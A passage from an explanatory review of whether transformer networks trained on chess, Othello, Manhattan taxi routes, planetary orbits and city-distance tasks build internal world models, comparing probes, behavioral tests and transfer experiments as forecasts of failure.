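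Networks trained with the objective that teaches all legal moves usually lasted longer under attack, but many broke down once a game went past the 150-move limit on the training games. A network that computed the board and applied the rules to it should not be affected by the length of the game.

Besides illegal moves, the attack's successes included false predictions that the game had ended. These made up about half of the successes against the network trained on 10 million random games by next-token prediction. False endings also break the rules, but they are weaker evidence than illegal moves that the network had lost track of the pieces.

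### Whether the chess networks use the board

Balogh and Jelasity also built an attack on the board probe, in which White chose the move that most increased the probe's error. The attack made the probe less accurate but was poor at producing illegal moves. Against the next-token network trained on 10 million random games, it produced one 54% of the time, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random. In more than 80% of the attack's successes against networks trained on the three largest collections, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule out the illegal move the network made.

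Training the networks jointly with a probe made little difference to their soundness. The change to the activations that would most improve the probe's reading of the board was almost at right angles to the change that would most improve the next prediction. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board state their probes read has little or no causal role in most of the networks.

This contradicts the Othello edits at most indirectly. The chess probes read only the last layer, where a network must have its next move ready and the board may be left over from earlier steps, whereas the edits to Othello-GPT began in the middle layers. Balogh and Jelasity did not run the more direct test of editing the represented board and checking whether the predicted moves changed to match. Their chess networks might use a board in earlier layers, but the accuracy of a last-layer probe is not evidence that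 they do.

### Chess with the board supplied

A network can also play illegal moves because it misapplies the rules to a correct board. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, isolated this cause by giving a network the current position as a line of text, so that it had nothing to track. They removed every position that can arise only when a pawn promotes, such as one with three white queens, and then trained the network on about 525 million positions labeled with Stockfish's preferred move.

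The network's move was legal on all 1,000 ordinary test boards. It was also legal on 97.2% of boards with extra pieces, about 96.5% of starting positions with the back row shuffled, and 90.2% of artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. The rules of movement carried over well, though not perfectly, to boards unlike any in training. If errors were independent, a network whose moves were legal 97% of the time would still make at least one illegal move in about 70% of games in which it moved 40 times.

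The quality of play carried over much less well. The network chose Stockfish's top move on 56% of ordinary test boards but only 2% of the boards full of knights. Even a perfect reading of the board would therefore not have been enough to forecast legal play exactly, and it would have been a poor predictor of how well the network played.

### What probe accuracy predicted

In Othello, the board probe correctly ranked the network trained on random games above the one trained on championship games. The nonlinear probe's lowest error rates were 1.7% and 9.4%, respectively. Cao and colleagues describe a coherence test, based on automata theory, in which the championship network gave different predictions for the same board and produced mostly invalid games once a small share of its moves had been replaced by other legal ones. The random-game network did not have this weakness. But the networks'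 rates of illegal moves, 0.01% for the random-game network and 5.17% for the championship network, give the same ranking and can be measured without access to activations. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that Othello models with nearly perfect legal play did not rely on the board when they learned new tasks, so legal play did not show that a network would use the board for anything else.

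Balogh and Jelasity's chess results can be compared across six networks, all trained by ordinary next-token prediction. The attack is a variant that maximizes the combined probability of all illegal replies. Probe accuracy covers only squares that are occupied or that the probe classifies as occupied.

| Training games | Probe accuracy | Legal moves in ordinary games | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
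| Random, 500,000 | 60% | 96.34% | 100% |
| High-quality, 500,000 | 75% | 96.40% | 100% |
| Random, 2 million | 79% | 99.14% | 99.9% |
| Random, 10 million | 88% | 99.86% | 99.4% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 89% | 99.77% | 64.4% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 92% | 99.85% | 48.1% |

Probe accuracy never ranks a weaker network above a stronger one, whereas the rate of legal moves ranks first a network that the attack almost always defeated. Perplexity is little help because random games are harder to predict no matter how well a network has learned the rules. The probe therefore has a slight advantage over the measures that take less work, but six networks trained on different kinds of games are a small and uneven sample.

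Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much the networks differed in reliability, since accuracies of 88% and 89% went with attack success rates of 99.4% and 64.4%, respectively. Accuracy was also uninformative for networks trained jointly with a probe. The probe trained jointly with a network on 10 million random games identified almost every piece correctly, yet the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. A developer who trained a network this way would have raised its probe accuracy without making it noticeably more reliable.

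None of these comparisons shows how far in advance probes could predict a network's behavior. The researchers fitted their probes to networks that had finished training, when they could already have found the illegal moves by playing against the networks.

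## A network trained on Manhattan taxi rides

Two groups of researchers studied the same network, which continues taxi routes through Manhattan, and disagreed about whether it contains a coherent map of the city. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested the network's outputs and concluded that its map was incoherent. Two years later, Beckmann and colleagues examined its activations and found an almost complete map. Both groups saw the network fail when detours forced it off its route, so a forecaster can compare how much warning of that failure each kind of test would have given.

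### Three kinds of rides

Vafa and colleagues took pickup and dropoff points from New York City's taxi records and represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each ride starts with one token for the origin and one for the destination, followed by compass directions, such as N or SW, and a token that ends the ride. Only the first two tokens name places, so the network has to infer the taxi's position from its turns.

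The researchers generated three sets of rides and trained transformers on each:

- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million rides along the shortest route.
- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million rides along routes that become the shortest after random changes to the street lengths, which imitate traffic.
- **Random walks:** 91 million rides that wander through the streets.

The best model for shortest paths had 89 million weights, and the best models for the other two sets each had 1.5 billion. On new pairs of origin and destination, all three models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the shortest-path model found the shortest route for 97% of the pairs.

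### Two rides that end at the same corner

The usual behavioral test is whether the network's most probable next turn is legal. Vafa and colleagues use a simplified Connect Four to show that a program can score well on this kind of test without keeping track of the board. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards.

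A better test follows from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. The theorem implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. If the states differ, the shortest continuation that is legal after only one of the histories may be many steps long.

Suppose two taxis leave the same corner for the same destination. One goes east and then north, the other north and then east, so both reach the same intersection. The same continuations are now legal for both, including "east, south". After the first ride, the network gives "east" a probability of 60% and then "south" 30%. After the second, it gives "east" 55% and then "south" only 0.4%. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The network therefore accepts "east, south" after one ride and rejects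 it after the other, as if the taxis were at different intersections. The next-turn test misses this error because "east" is legal and the most probable next turn after both rides.

In the compression test, the researchers sample 30 complete continuations after one ride in a pair and check them after the other. The pair fails if even one continuation is rejected. The score is the average share of pairs that pass.

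The distinction test compares pairs of rides that end in different states. Suppose one taxi is at corner P and the other is at corner Q, and both can turn east. The street ends one block east of Q, so "east, east" is legal only from P. A network with a correct map should accept that sequence after the ride to P and reject it after the ride to Q. Recall is the share of real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of differences in the network's predictions that are real.

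### Scores and detours

Vafa and colleagues also fitted a linear probe for the taxi's current intersection to the last layer of each model.

| Training rides | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

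The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly but fails the compression test half the time. Its compression score was 1.00 when continuations were limited to one turn, so these failures appear only further along the route.

The random-walk model did better than the noisy-path model with the same architecture and fewer training tokens (about 4.7 billion against 8.4 billion, counting repeated passes), so the amount of training does not explain its lead. Random walks do, however, cover more of the moves a taxi could make. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a separate experiment on small grids, where training on random walks produced a map-like representation and training on shortest paths produced a method that depended on the particular sequence of moves.

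To simulate detours, Vafa and colleagues gave each turn the model chose a fixed probability of being replaced by a random legal turn. They always left a legal way to reach the destination in fewer than 100 moves. The table gives the share of rides that still reached the destination by a valid route.

| Training rides | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
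| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path model completed 69% of rides when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, but this result is worse than it looks. Its training rides average about 40 turns, so roughly two thirds of similar rides would have no detour. A single detour must therefore have been enough to make the model fail on most of the rest.

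The random-walk model is far more robust. Its success at the 75% rate fell from 74% to 51% when the researchers replaced turns with the legal turns it assigned the lowest probability.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by each model's routes. They kept the true intersections and added a false street only when a route could not otherwise be explained. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would have to pass over the streets between their ends. As a control, the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan, so they concluded that occasional errors on a correct map did not explain the model's false streets.

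### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk model, which they call TaxiGPT. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave a direction in activation space representing that intersection. They then identified intersections on new rides by choosing the direction that best matched the activations. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was correct on at least 90% of visits.

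To check whether TaxiGPT uses these directions, the researchers chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. While the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted its direction from the activations and added the other's. The model then made the move that leads from the other intersection to the destination in 93% of 200 trials. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of trials when the researchers used the directions of random intersections.

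The network's activations also encode the streets. Linear probes used the activations at an intersection to predict where each legal move would lead. They were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of the fitting, compared with 0.03% when the answers were shuffled.

TaxiGPT also keeps a running record of its position. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information from earlier steps of a ride, their accuracy in reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. A separate pair of directions acts as a compass pointing to the destination. When they removed this pair, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the share of long rides that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%. Making legal moves and reaching the destination therefore depend on different parts of the network.

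### Superposition and the failures

A network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it makes features interfere with each other.

Suppose the network's activations consist of only two numbers, with (1, 0) as the direction for corner A and (0.6, 0.8) as the direction for corner B. If the taxi is at A and the network represents that position with a strength of 10, the activations are (10, 0). Their dot products with the two directions are 10 for A and 6 for B. Noise that adds 3 to the second number raises B to 8.4, which is still below A. But if the network represents A with a strength of only 4, the same noise produces (4, 3), which gives 4 for A and 4.8 for B. The network then outputs a turn suited to B, which may be illegal at A.

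TaxiGPT represents 4,516 intersections as directions in activations of 1,600 numbers, and most of the variation among these directions lies in 244 dimensions. The average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbor is 48 degrees, close to the 53 degrees in the example. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so the network can confuse two of them and still make a legal turn. Its record of earlier positions often lets it recover.

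The position signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides meet both conditions. On the routes that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their maps, the share was 5.4%, and those positions accounted for 57% of the rides that left the street network. Removing the noise from the position signal at those positions cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

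Detours have the same effect, according to Beckmann and colleagues. A single forced turn does not noticeably weaken the position signal. But the least likely legal turn usually leads away from the destination, so repeated detours produce long rides that are still far from the destination. Confusion about position could also explain the strange streets in the reconstructed map. If the network continues as though the taxi were at another intersection, a false street to that intersection makes the rest of the route fit, a pattern that random errors in a correct route would not create.

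Beckmann and colleagues also dispute what the compression test measures. In 146 pairs of rides that ended at the same intersection, they read the correct intersection from the activations after both rides every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the rides fixed and lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Longer continuations make failure more likely because a single rejected turn fails the pair. Thirty continuations of 80 turns contain 2,400 turns, so if rejections were independent and occurred once in 3,500 turns, about half of all pairs would fail.

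The account is convincing for illegal moves but incomplete for detours. When the researchers added the correct intersection's direction after every move, the share of map-drawing rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Success on the hardest detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, so about three quarters of the failures remained. A stronger or better placed edit might remove more of them.

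### Indicators during training

Beckmann and colleagues propose using their measurements to compare models. They consider the most useful to be the share of intersections that they can identify on at least 90% of visits. This share was 12.7% for the shortest-path model, 17.1% for the noisy-path model and 99.6% for TaxiGPT. Their defense of the internal map therefore does not extend to the shortest-path and noisy-path models, the two that detours damaged most.

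It also shows how much the original location probe missed, since that probe scored above 90% on all three models. On the shortest-path model, a linear probe identified the position 92.3% of the time, while the averaged directions identified it 53.9% of the time. Yet edits along the averaged directions changed the model's predicted turn to the intended one in 35.5% of trials, compared with 20.5% for edits using the linear probe.

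Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller random-walk model and measured it at 12 checkpoints to see when each capacity appears. They ran the behavioral tests at seven of these checkpoints.

| Training step | Legal moves read correctly | Compass error | Intersections identified | Rides without illegal moves | Success with detours | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | 78° | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0% | 0.40 |
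| 1,500 | 87% | 25° | 9% | 3.3% | 4% | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 19° | 71% | 49% | 29% | 0.08 |
| 45,000 | 99% | 19° | 98% | 87% | 60% | 0.33 |
| 300,000 | 99% | 18° | 99.6% | 95% | 77% | 0.48 |

The model first learns which moves are legal and roughly which direction the destination is in. Later, it starts to distinguish individual intersections reliably, and its handling of detours improves at about the same time. Learning the direction early doesn't reliably predict that improvement. The shortest-path and noisy-path models can also estimate the direction, with errors of 26 and 23 degrees, but both fail completely when detours are frequent.

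Identification of intersections is a better indicator, but its lead time is unknown. By step 10,000 it had reached 71% of its final value, while success with detours had reached 38%. Most of the rise in identification came after step 1,500, and the researchers did not run the detour test again until step 10,000. They also used the finished model to choose which layer to read, and followed only one run.

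Two other measures would have misled a forecaster. The compression score was 0.40 at step 200, when almost every ride contained an illegal move, because the network can predict the same wrong continuations for two rides. In one of the tests for streets, the researchers insert an intersection's direction and see which intersection becomes active after a move. The score on this test rose to 59% by step 30,000, then fell to 32% while navigation kept improving.

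### Whether failure shows absence

*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* (2025) raises a general objection to conclusions like Vafa and colleagues'. It says that anyone who claims a model lacks a robust world model must either look inside the model or argue that the behavioral test fully elicited its abilities. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, by prompting, sampling or further training. *The Elicitation Game* gives a reason for caution, since researchers have repeatedly drawn hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

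The objection is strongest when a test depends on prompting. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, and different prompts might have changed that score. TaxiGPT has no such prompts to vary. The nearest equivalent is the edit that reinforces its position, and that edit supplies the right answer to part of the task. This edit shows that the network can use its map when given its position, but a taxi on a detour would not have this help.

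The objection also doesn't settle what a forecaster should measure. Showing that elicitation was complete is very hard, so someone who believes the network has a hidden world model can always ask for another attempt. *Position* (2026) favors behavioral tests and treats internal analysis as a complement, but notes that findings from internal analysis are hard to turn into descriptions of behavior that hold across settings. Barez and colleagues accept that results on a finite set of tests do not establish the mechanism behind them, but they consider behavioral tests essential for deciding what to investigate.

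The two groups are partly answering different questions. Vafa and colleagues say a model has recovered the world only if it accepts all legal continuations and no others. TaxiGPT fails that standard regardless of what its activations contain. Beckmann and colleagues refute the further inference that its internal map must be incoherent.

### Which test would have given warning

For the three original models, Vafa and colleagues' tests would have predicted the detour failures better than existing measures. The models ranked equally on the legal-move test, and a location probe score of 91% did not reveal that a single detour could make a ride fail. Compression ranked the three models in the same order as their success with random detours at the 1% and 10% rates. Distinction recall separated the two fragile models from the robust one by a wide margin. But the researchers ran all these tests on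 finished models, so this was a prediction about another test, not about a later stage of training. Vafa was still surprised by how quickly performance deteriorated with detours, according to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*.

Later models make compression look less reliable as a guide to how well a model handles detours. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same random walks for six passes instead of one. Their ordinary model scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of rides at the 75% random-detour rate. A version that also learned to predict several tokens jointly scored only 0.32 but completed 87%. A third version, which learned to predict its own next activations, completed 95%.

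Location probes are no better at predicting how well the model handles detours. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) retrained the shortest-path model with several objectives. The best objective raised the probe's accuracy from 93% to 97%, but success with detours at the 1% rate rose only from 69% to 73%.

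The stricter internal indicator would have identified the two fragile models if it had existed in 2024. It would have been falsely reassuring about TaxiGPT, which had an almost perfect map but failed on more than a third of the hardest detours. The indicator also cannot rank the better models. The smaller random-walk model scores 99.7% and TaxiGPT 99.6%, but the smaller model succeeds on 78% of those detours and TaxiGPT on only 63%. The rate at which each model loses its position does match this difference, at 0.56% of steps for the smaller model and 1.52% for TaxiGPT. But Beckmann and colleagues measured that rate on long, unfamiliar rides, where a forecaster could have counted the failures directly.

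Their account is more useful for predicting where TaxiGPT will fail next than Vafa and colleagues' scores, which don't identify the tasks that will cause failures. The account implies that TaxiGPT will make illegal moves in any task that leaves the taxi far from its destination late in a ride, even if nobody forces a detour.

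## Planetary orbits and invented cities as tests of transfer

The detour tests put a network in unusual conditions but left its task unchanged. A forecaster also needs to know whether a representation will help when a network learns something new. Researchers call this transfer, and they usually test it by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished network on a smaller set of examples. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a network that predicts planetary orbits to predict the forces behind them. In another, they trained a network that had learned the positions of real cities to learn the positions of 100 invented ones.

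### How the inductive bias probe works

A few examples never settle how to treat new cases, so every learner favors some ways of extrapolating over others. This preference is its inductive bias. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa, who also led the original taxi study, and three colleagues use it to test for a world model. Their reasoning is that a network with a world model should extrapolate as though only the state of the world mattered. Despite its name, the inductive bias probe is not a linear probe and needs no access to activations. For Othello it works as follows:

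1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1. All move sequences that lead to a board share its label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labeled sequences.
3. Record the labels that this copy predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 copies.
5. Compare the copies' predictions for pairs of sequences.

Accuracy is not the point, because the examples do not determine the label of a board that is missing from them. What matters is whether the copies treat two routes to the same board alike. The researchers use two scores:

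R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

If two orders of play lead to the same board and 85 of the 100 copies give both the same label, R-IB for that pair is 0.85. If two sequences lead to different boards and 30 copies give them different labels, D-IB for that pair is 0.30. Both scores are necessary because a network that gave every sequence the same label would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. The researchers rescale both scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect.

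In randomly chosen games, two sequences that reach the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by checking whether the moves match. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves.

Planets need a continuous version, because their states vary smoothly. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of a planet's state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then measured how similarly the fine-tuned copies treat two inputs:

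similarity(x₁, x₂) = −average of (prediction for x₁ − prediction for x₂)²

For comparison, they computed the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that learns from the same outputs but receives the true state. If the network extrapolates from the state, it should treat inputs as similar when the oracle does.

### Five wrong laws of gravity

The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its input was a list of positions, each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins. The network predicted orbits very well. Its mean squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position, and it was still about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

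In the inductive bias probe, by contrast, the fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in nearly the same state.

The researchers then tested whether the network could learn to predict force. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star depends on their masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

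They first fine-tuned the network on the forces at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. Next they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They took five random samples of its predictions and ran symbolic regression on each sample, which is an automated search for a formula that fits the data.

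| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. An oracle that looked up the two most similar known states recovered the true law all five times, so the data were not to blame. The test was also lenient, since the researchers included two force values from every test system in the training data and scored only moments that resembled the training examples. But a formula search returns a formula even when predictions are merely noisy, so the table is weak evidence that the network computes any of these five. It is good evidence that the network's predictions follow no simple law.

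In the paper's main simulation, a star far outweighs its planets, which could hide the role of mass. The December 2025 version therefore includes another network trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. The search returned m₁/exp(r), which at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the coordinates of simulated planets with 10 of 450 force values filled in, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the rest were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now well behind the best available.

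### The other domains and a missing minus sign

The researchers also tested networks on a much simpler world, a line of two to five positions where an agent steps left, steps right or stays put. The networks did well on the shortest lines and worse on longer ones. With five positions, an LSTM (an older design that reads its input one step at a time) scored 0.78 on R-IB and 0.92 on D-IB. A transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68, although its moves were always legal.

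For Othello, they compared pretrained and untrained versions of five kinds of network, with the pretraining done on games. They also fine-tuned the networks on three new tasks that depend only on the board. The task shown here is to identify which color has more discs.

| Network | R-IB, untrained → pretrained | D-IB, untrained → pretrained | Accuracy on new task, untrained → pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
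| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 76% → 79% |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 79% → 90% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75% → 96% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 82% → 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82% → 97% |

The researchers suggest that the pretrained networks group boards by their legal moves. For the pretrained transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the networks often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves. Editing experiments show that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to choose moves, so a network may use a representation for its original task without relying on it when it learns another task from a few examples.

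The scores are less convincing as a forecast of transfer. Pretraining left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, yet raised its accuracy on the new task by 20 points. Recalculated from the ten networks in the paper's tables, the correlations between the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and accuracy on the three new tasks are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with better ratios transferred worse. The correlations are also negative, at roughly −0.6 to −0.7, among the five pretrained networks alone. The paper claims that networks with better scores transfer better, but it reports the correlations without their signs, as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96.

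The share of legal moves, which is much easier to compute, predicted transfer better than the ratio did. The pretrained RNN had the lowest share (99.2%) and the LSTM the next lowest (99.6%), and these two were the weakest on all three new tasks, yet the ratio ranks the RNN first. For the orbits, the ordinary measure did not reveal the failure, since the model predicted positions almost perfectly but its predictions of force were useless.

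### Whether the setup caused the failure

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply to the orbit experiment, attributes the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with its own random list of numbers, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to these lists in the published network. Its R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.86 for each coordinate, which is too imprecise to give reliable distances, and these are needed to compute the force.

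In small experiments on one-dimensional waves, they found that the map's error depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to produce an equally good map. But the network could hardly have predicted orbits so accurately without encoding precise positions, and Liu and colleagues accept that it might encode them nonlinearly.

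They then replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. A network with a context of 100 positions learned to represent the shape of the ellipse. Probes recovered that shape with an R² of 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. For a network with a context of only two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian, because Kepler described orbits as ellipses and Newton explained them by a force.

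The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately, so a forecaster who used prediction error to find the network with Newton's law would have picked the wrong one. However, the Newtonian result is less impressive than it sounds, because the next position is roughly twice the current one minus the previous one, plus a small term proportional to the force. A network given two positions therefore has little to compute besides the force.

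Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian network would work in radically unfamiliar situations. They measured probe scores, not performance on new tasks, so this remains open. Their work does show that the original failure may be due more to how the researchers encoded positions than to a general limitation of transformers.

### Seven tasks on one map

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) uses a world in which the experimenter controls both the map and the tasks. The world contains 5,075 real cities, each identified by a random number. A small transformer is never given the cities' coordinates. It learns from lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two cities. The other six tasks are to find the area of a triangle, an angle, a compass direction, and the perimeter of a polygon, and to determine whether a city lies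 inside a polygon and whether two line segments cross.

Park first trained a separate network on each task. On the angle task, the loss stayed flat while nearby cities began to cluster in the activations, then fell as a map formed. A linear probe's R² for the coordinates rose slightly before accuracy did, which Park likens to the hidden progress measures in studies of sudden learning. Park does not report how long before, and the relation between loss, accuracy and decodability differed from task to task. A network trained only on the crossing task never learned it, and the coordinates never became decodable from its activations, so the probe gave no false positive there.

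The representations were then nearly fixed after about 15% of training, although loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising for much longer. A forecaster watching only the map would have missed this later improvement. But the forecaster could have measured the map's near-final shape early, which would help in predicting anything that depends on that shape. Park did not test such a forecast.

### Comparing representations with CKA

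Coordinates were decodable from every network that learned its task, yet the representations looked quite different. Distance produced thread-like shapes, angle a smooth surface, and compass direction a set of separate clusters. To compare them, Park used centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, it starts from a table with one row and one column per city. Each entry is the dot product of two cities' activations, after subtraction of the average over all cities. If K and L are the tables for two networks,

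CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating a representation or changing its overall scale makes no difference.

Suppose two networks each represent three cities by one number per city. The first assigns them −1, 0 and 1, and the second −1, −1 and 2. Then ⟨K, L⟩ is 9, ‖K‖ is 2 and ‖L‖ is 6, so CKA is 9/12 = 0.75. This score is fairly high, even though the second network gives the first two cities the same number.

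CKA between networks trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48, excluding the network that failed to learn crossing, which scored close to zero. Among the networks that learned their task, the one trained on distance was the least similar to the rest. Networks trained on two tasks always scored above 0.84 with each other, even when they had no task in common. Networks could also learn crossing if they were trained on any other task with it. Park then trained one network on all seven tasks, and the world map was visible in the main directions of its activations without a probe.

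### Adding Atlantis

Park placed 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the seven-task network on 100,000 examples of one task involving them. If the network uses one map for all seven tasks, learning the cities' locations through one task should let it answer questions about them in the other six. Park scored each task from 0 (no better than before fine-tuning) to 1 (as good as for ordinary cities). For tasks with numerical answers, the scale is logarithmic, so if the average error is 1,000 before fine-tuning and 10 for ordinary cities, cutting it to 100 scores 0.5.

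Fine-tuning on angles improved answers on all the other tasks, while fine-tuning on distances helped only with distances. Tasks whose single-task networks had similar representations, as measured by CKA, tended to help each other more. This is surprising because the fine-tuned model was a separate network that had learned all seven tasks together. But Park calls the relation weak and gives no coefficient.

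Park then fine-tuned on all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks. Pairs that included distance did worse than that, so distance undid some of what the other task would have taught. A probe fitted to ordinary cities located the new ones with nearly ten times more error when the pair included distance, which means that the network had stored the new cities outside the map it used for ordinary ones. A network that saw the Atlantic cities from the start of training placed them as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the problem.

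The ordinary indicators would not have predicted this, because the distance network was accurate at its task and had decodable coordinates, and the seven-task network had an excellent map. CKA singled out distance in advance, but this required training a separate network for each task. A developer could instead measure the effect directly by fine-tuning on each task and testing the others. Park found only one harmful task, so nobody knows how often low CKA would wrongly flag a task as harmful.

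### Convergence or fracture

Two general hypotheses lead to different expectations about transfer. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that similarity between networks' representations correlates strongly with their performance on downstream tasks. One proposed cause of the convergence is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. If so, a network that has learned many tasks should already represent most of what a new one requires, and transfer should improve with scale.

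In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that good performance can hide a "fractured entangled representation". A network with this problem handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms (fractured), and abilities that should be independent interfere with each other (entangled). They expect such a network to fail where training data are sparse and to learn poorly. For example, if it does arithmetic separately for calculus and physics, a better method learned in calculus will not carry over to physics.

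Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones to vary. Each image was the output of a network that turned a pixel's position into a color. The researchers trained a second network of the same design to reproduce the skull. The bred network represented the skull's symmetry from its early layers on, while the trained one showed no symmetry until its output. Changing one weight in the bred network could widen the mouth or close an eye, whereas in the trained network it only distorted the picture. The comparison shows that networks can produce identical outputs in very different ways. However, these networks are very different from language models, and the experiment tested changes to the weights, not new inputs or tasks.

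Kumar and colleagues' examples from language models are harder to assess. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, which they say could mean either that the model had developed a unified way of doing arithmetic or that it had only covered more cases. Because success on familiar questions fits both explanations, only tests of new learning or sparse data can count against their hypothesis.

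The evidence for convergence also has problems. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, so a high score may reflect shared architecture. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects similarity scores for the similarity that arises by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes the results: after this correction, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappears, but models still increasingly agree on which items are close neighbors. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the rise when researchers apply it to the best-matching layers, so the question remains open. Agreement about neighbors alone would be a weak basis for forecasting transfer to a task like force prediction,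 which depends on exact distances.

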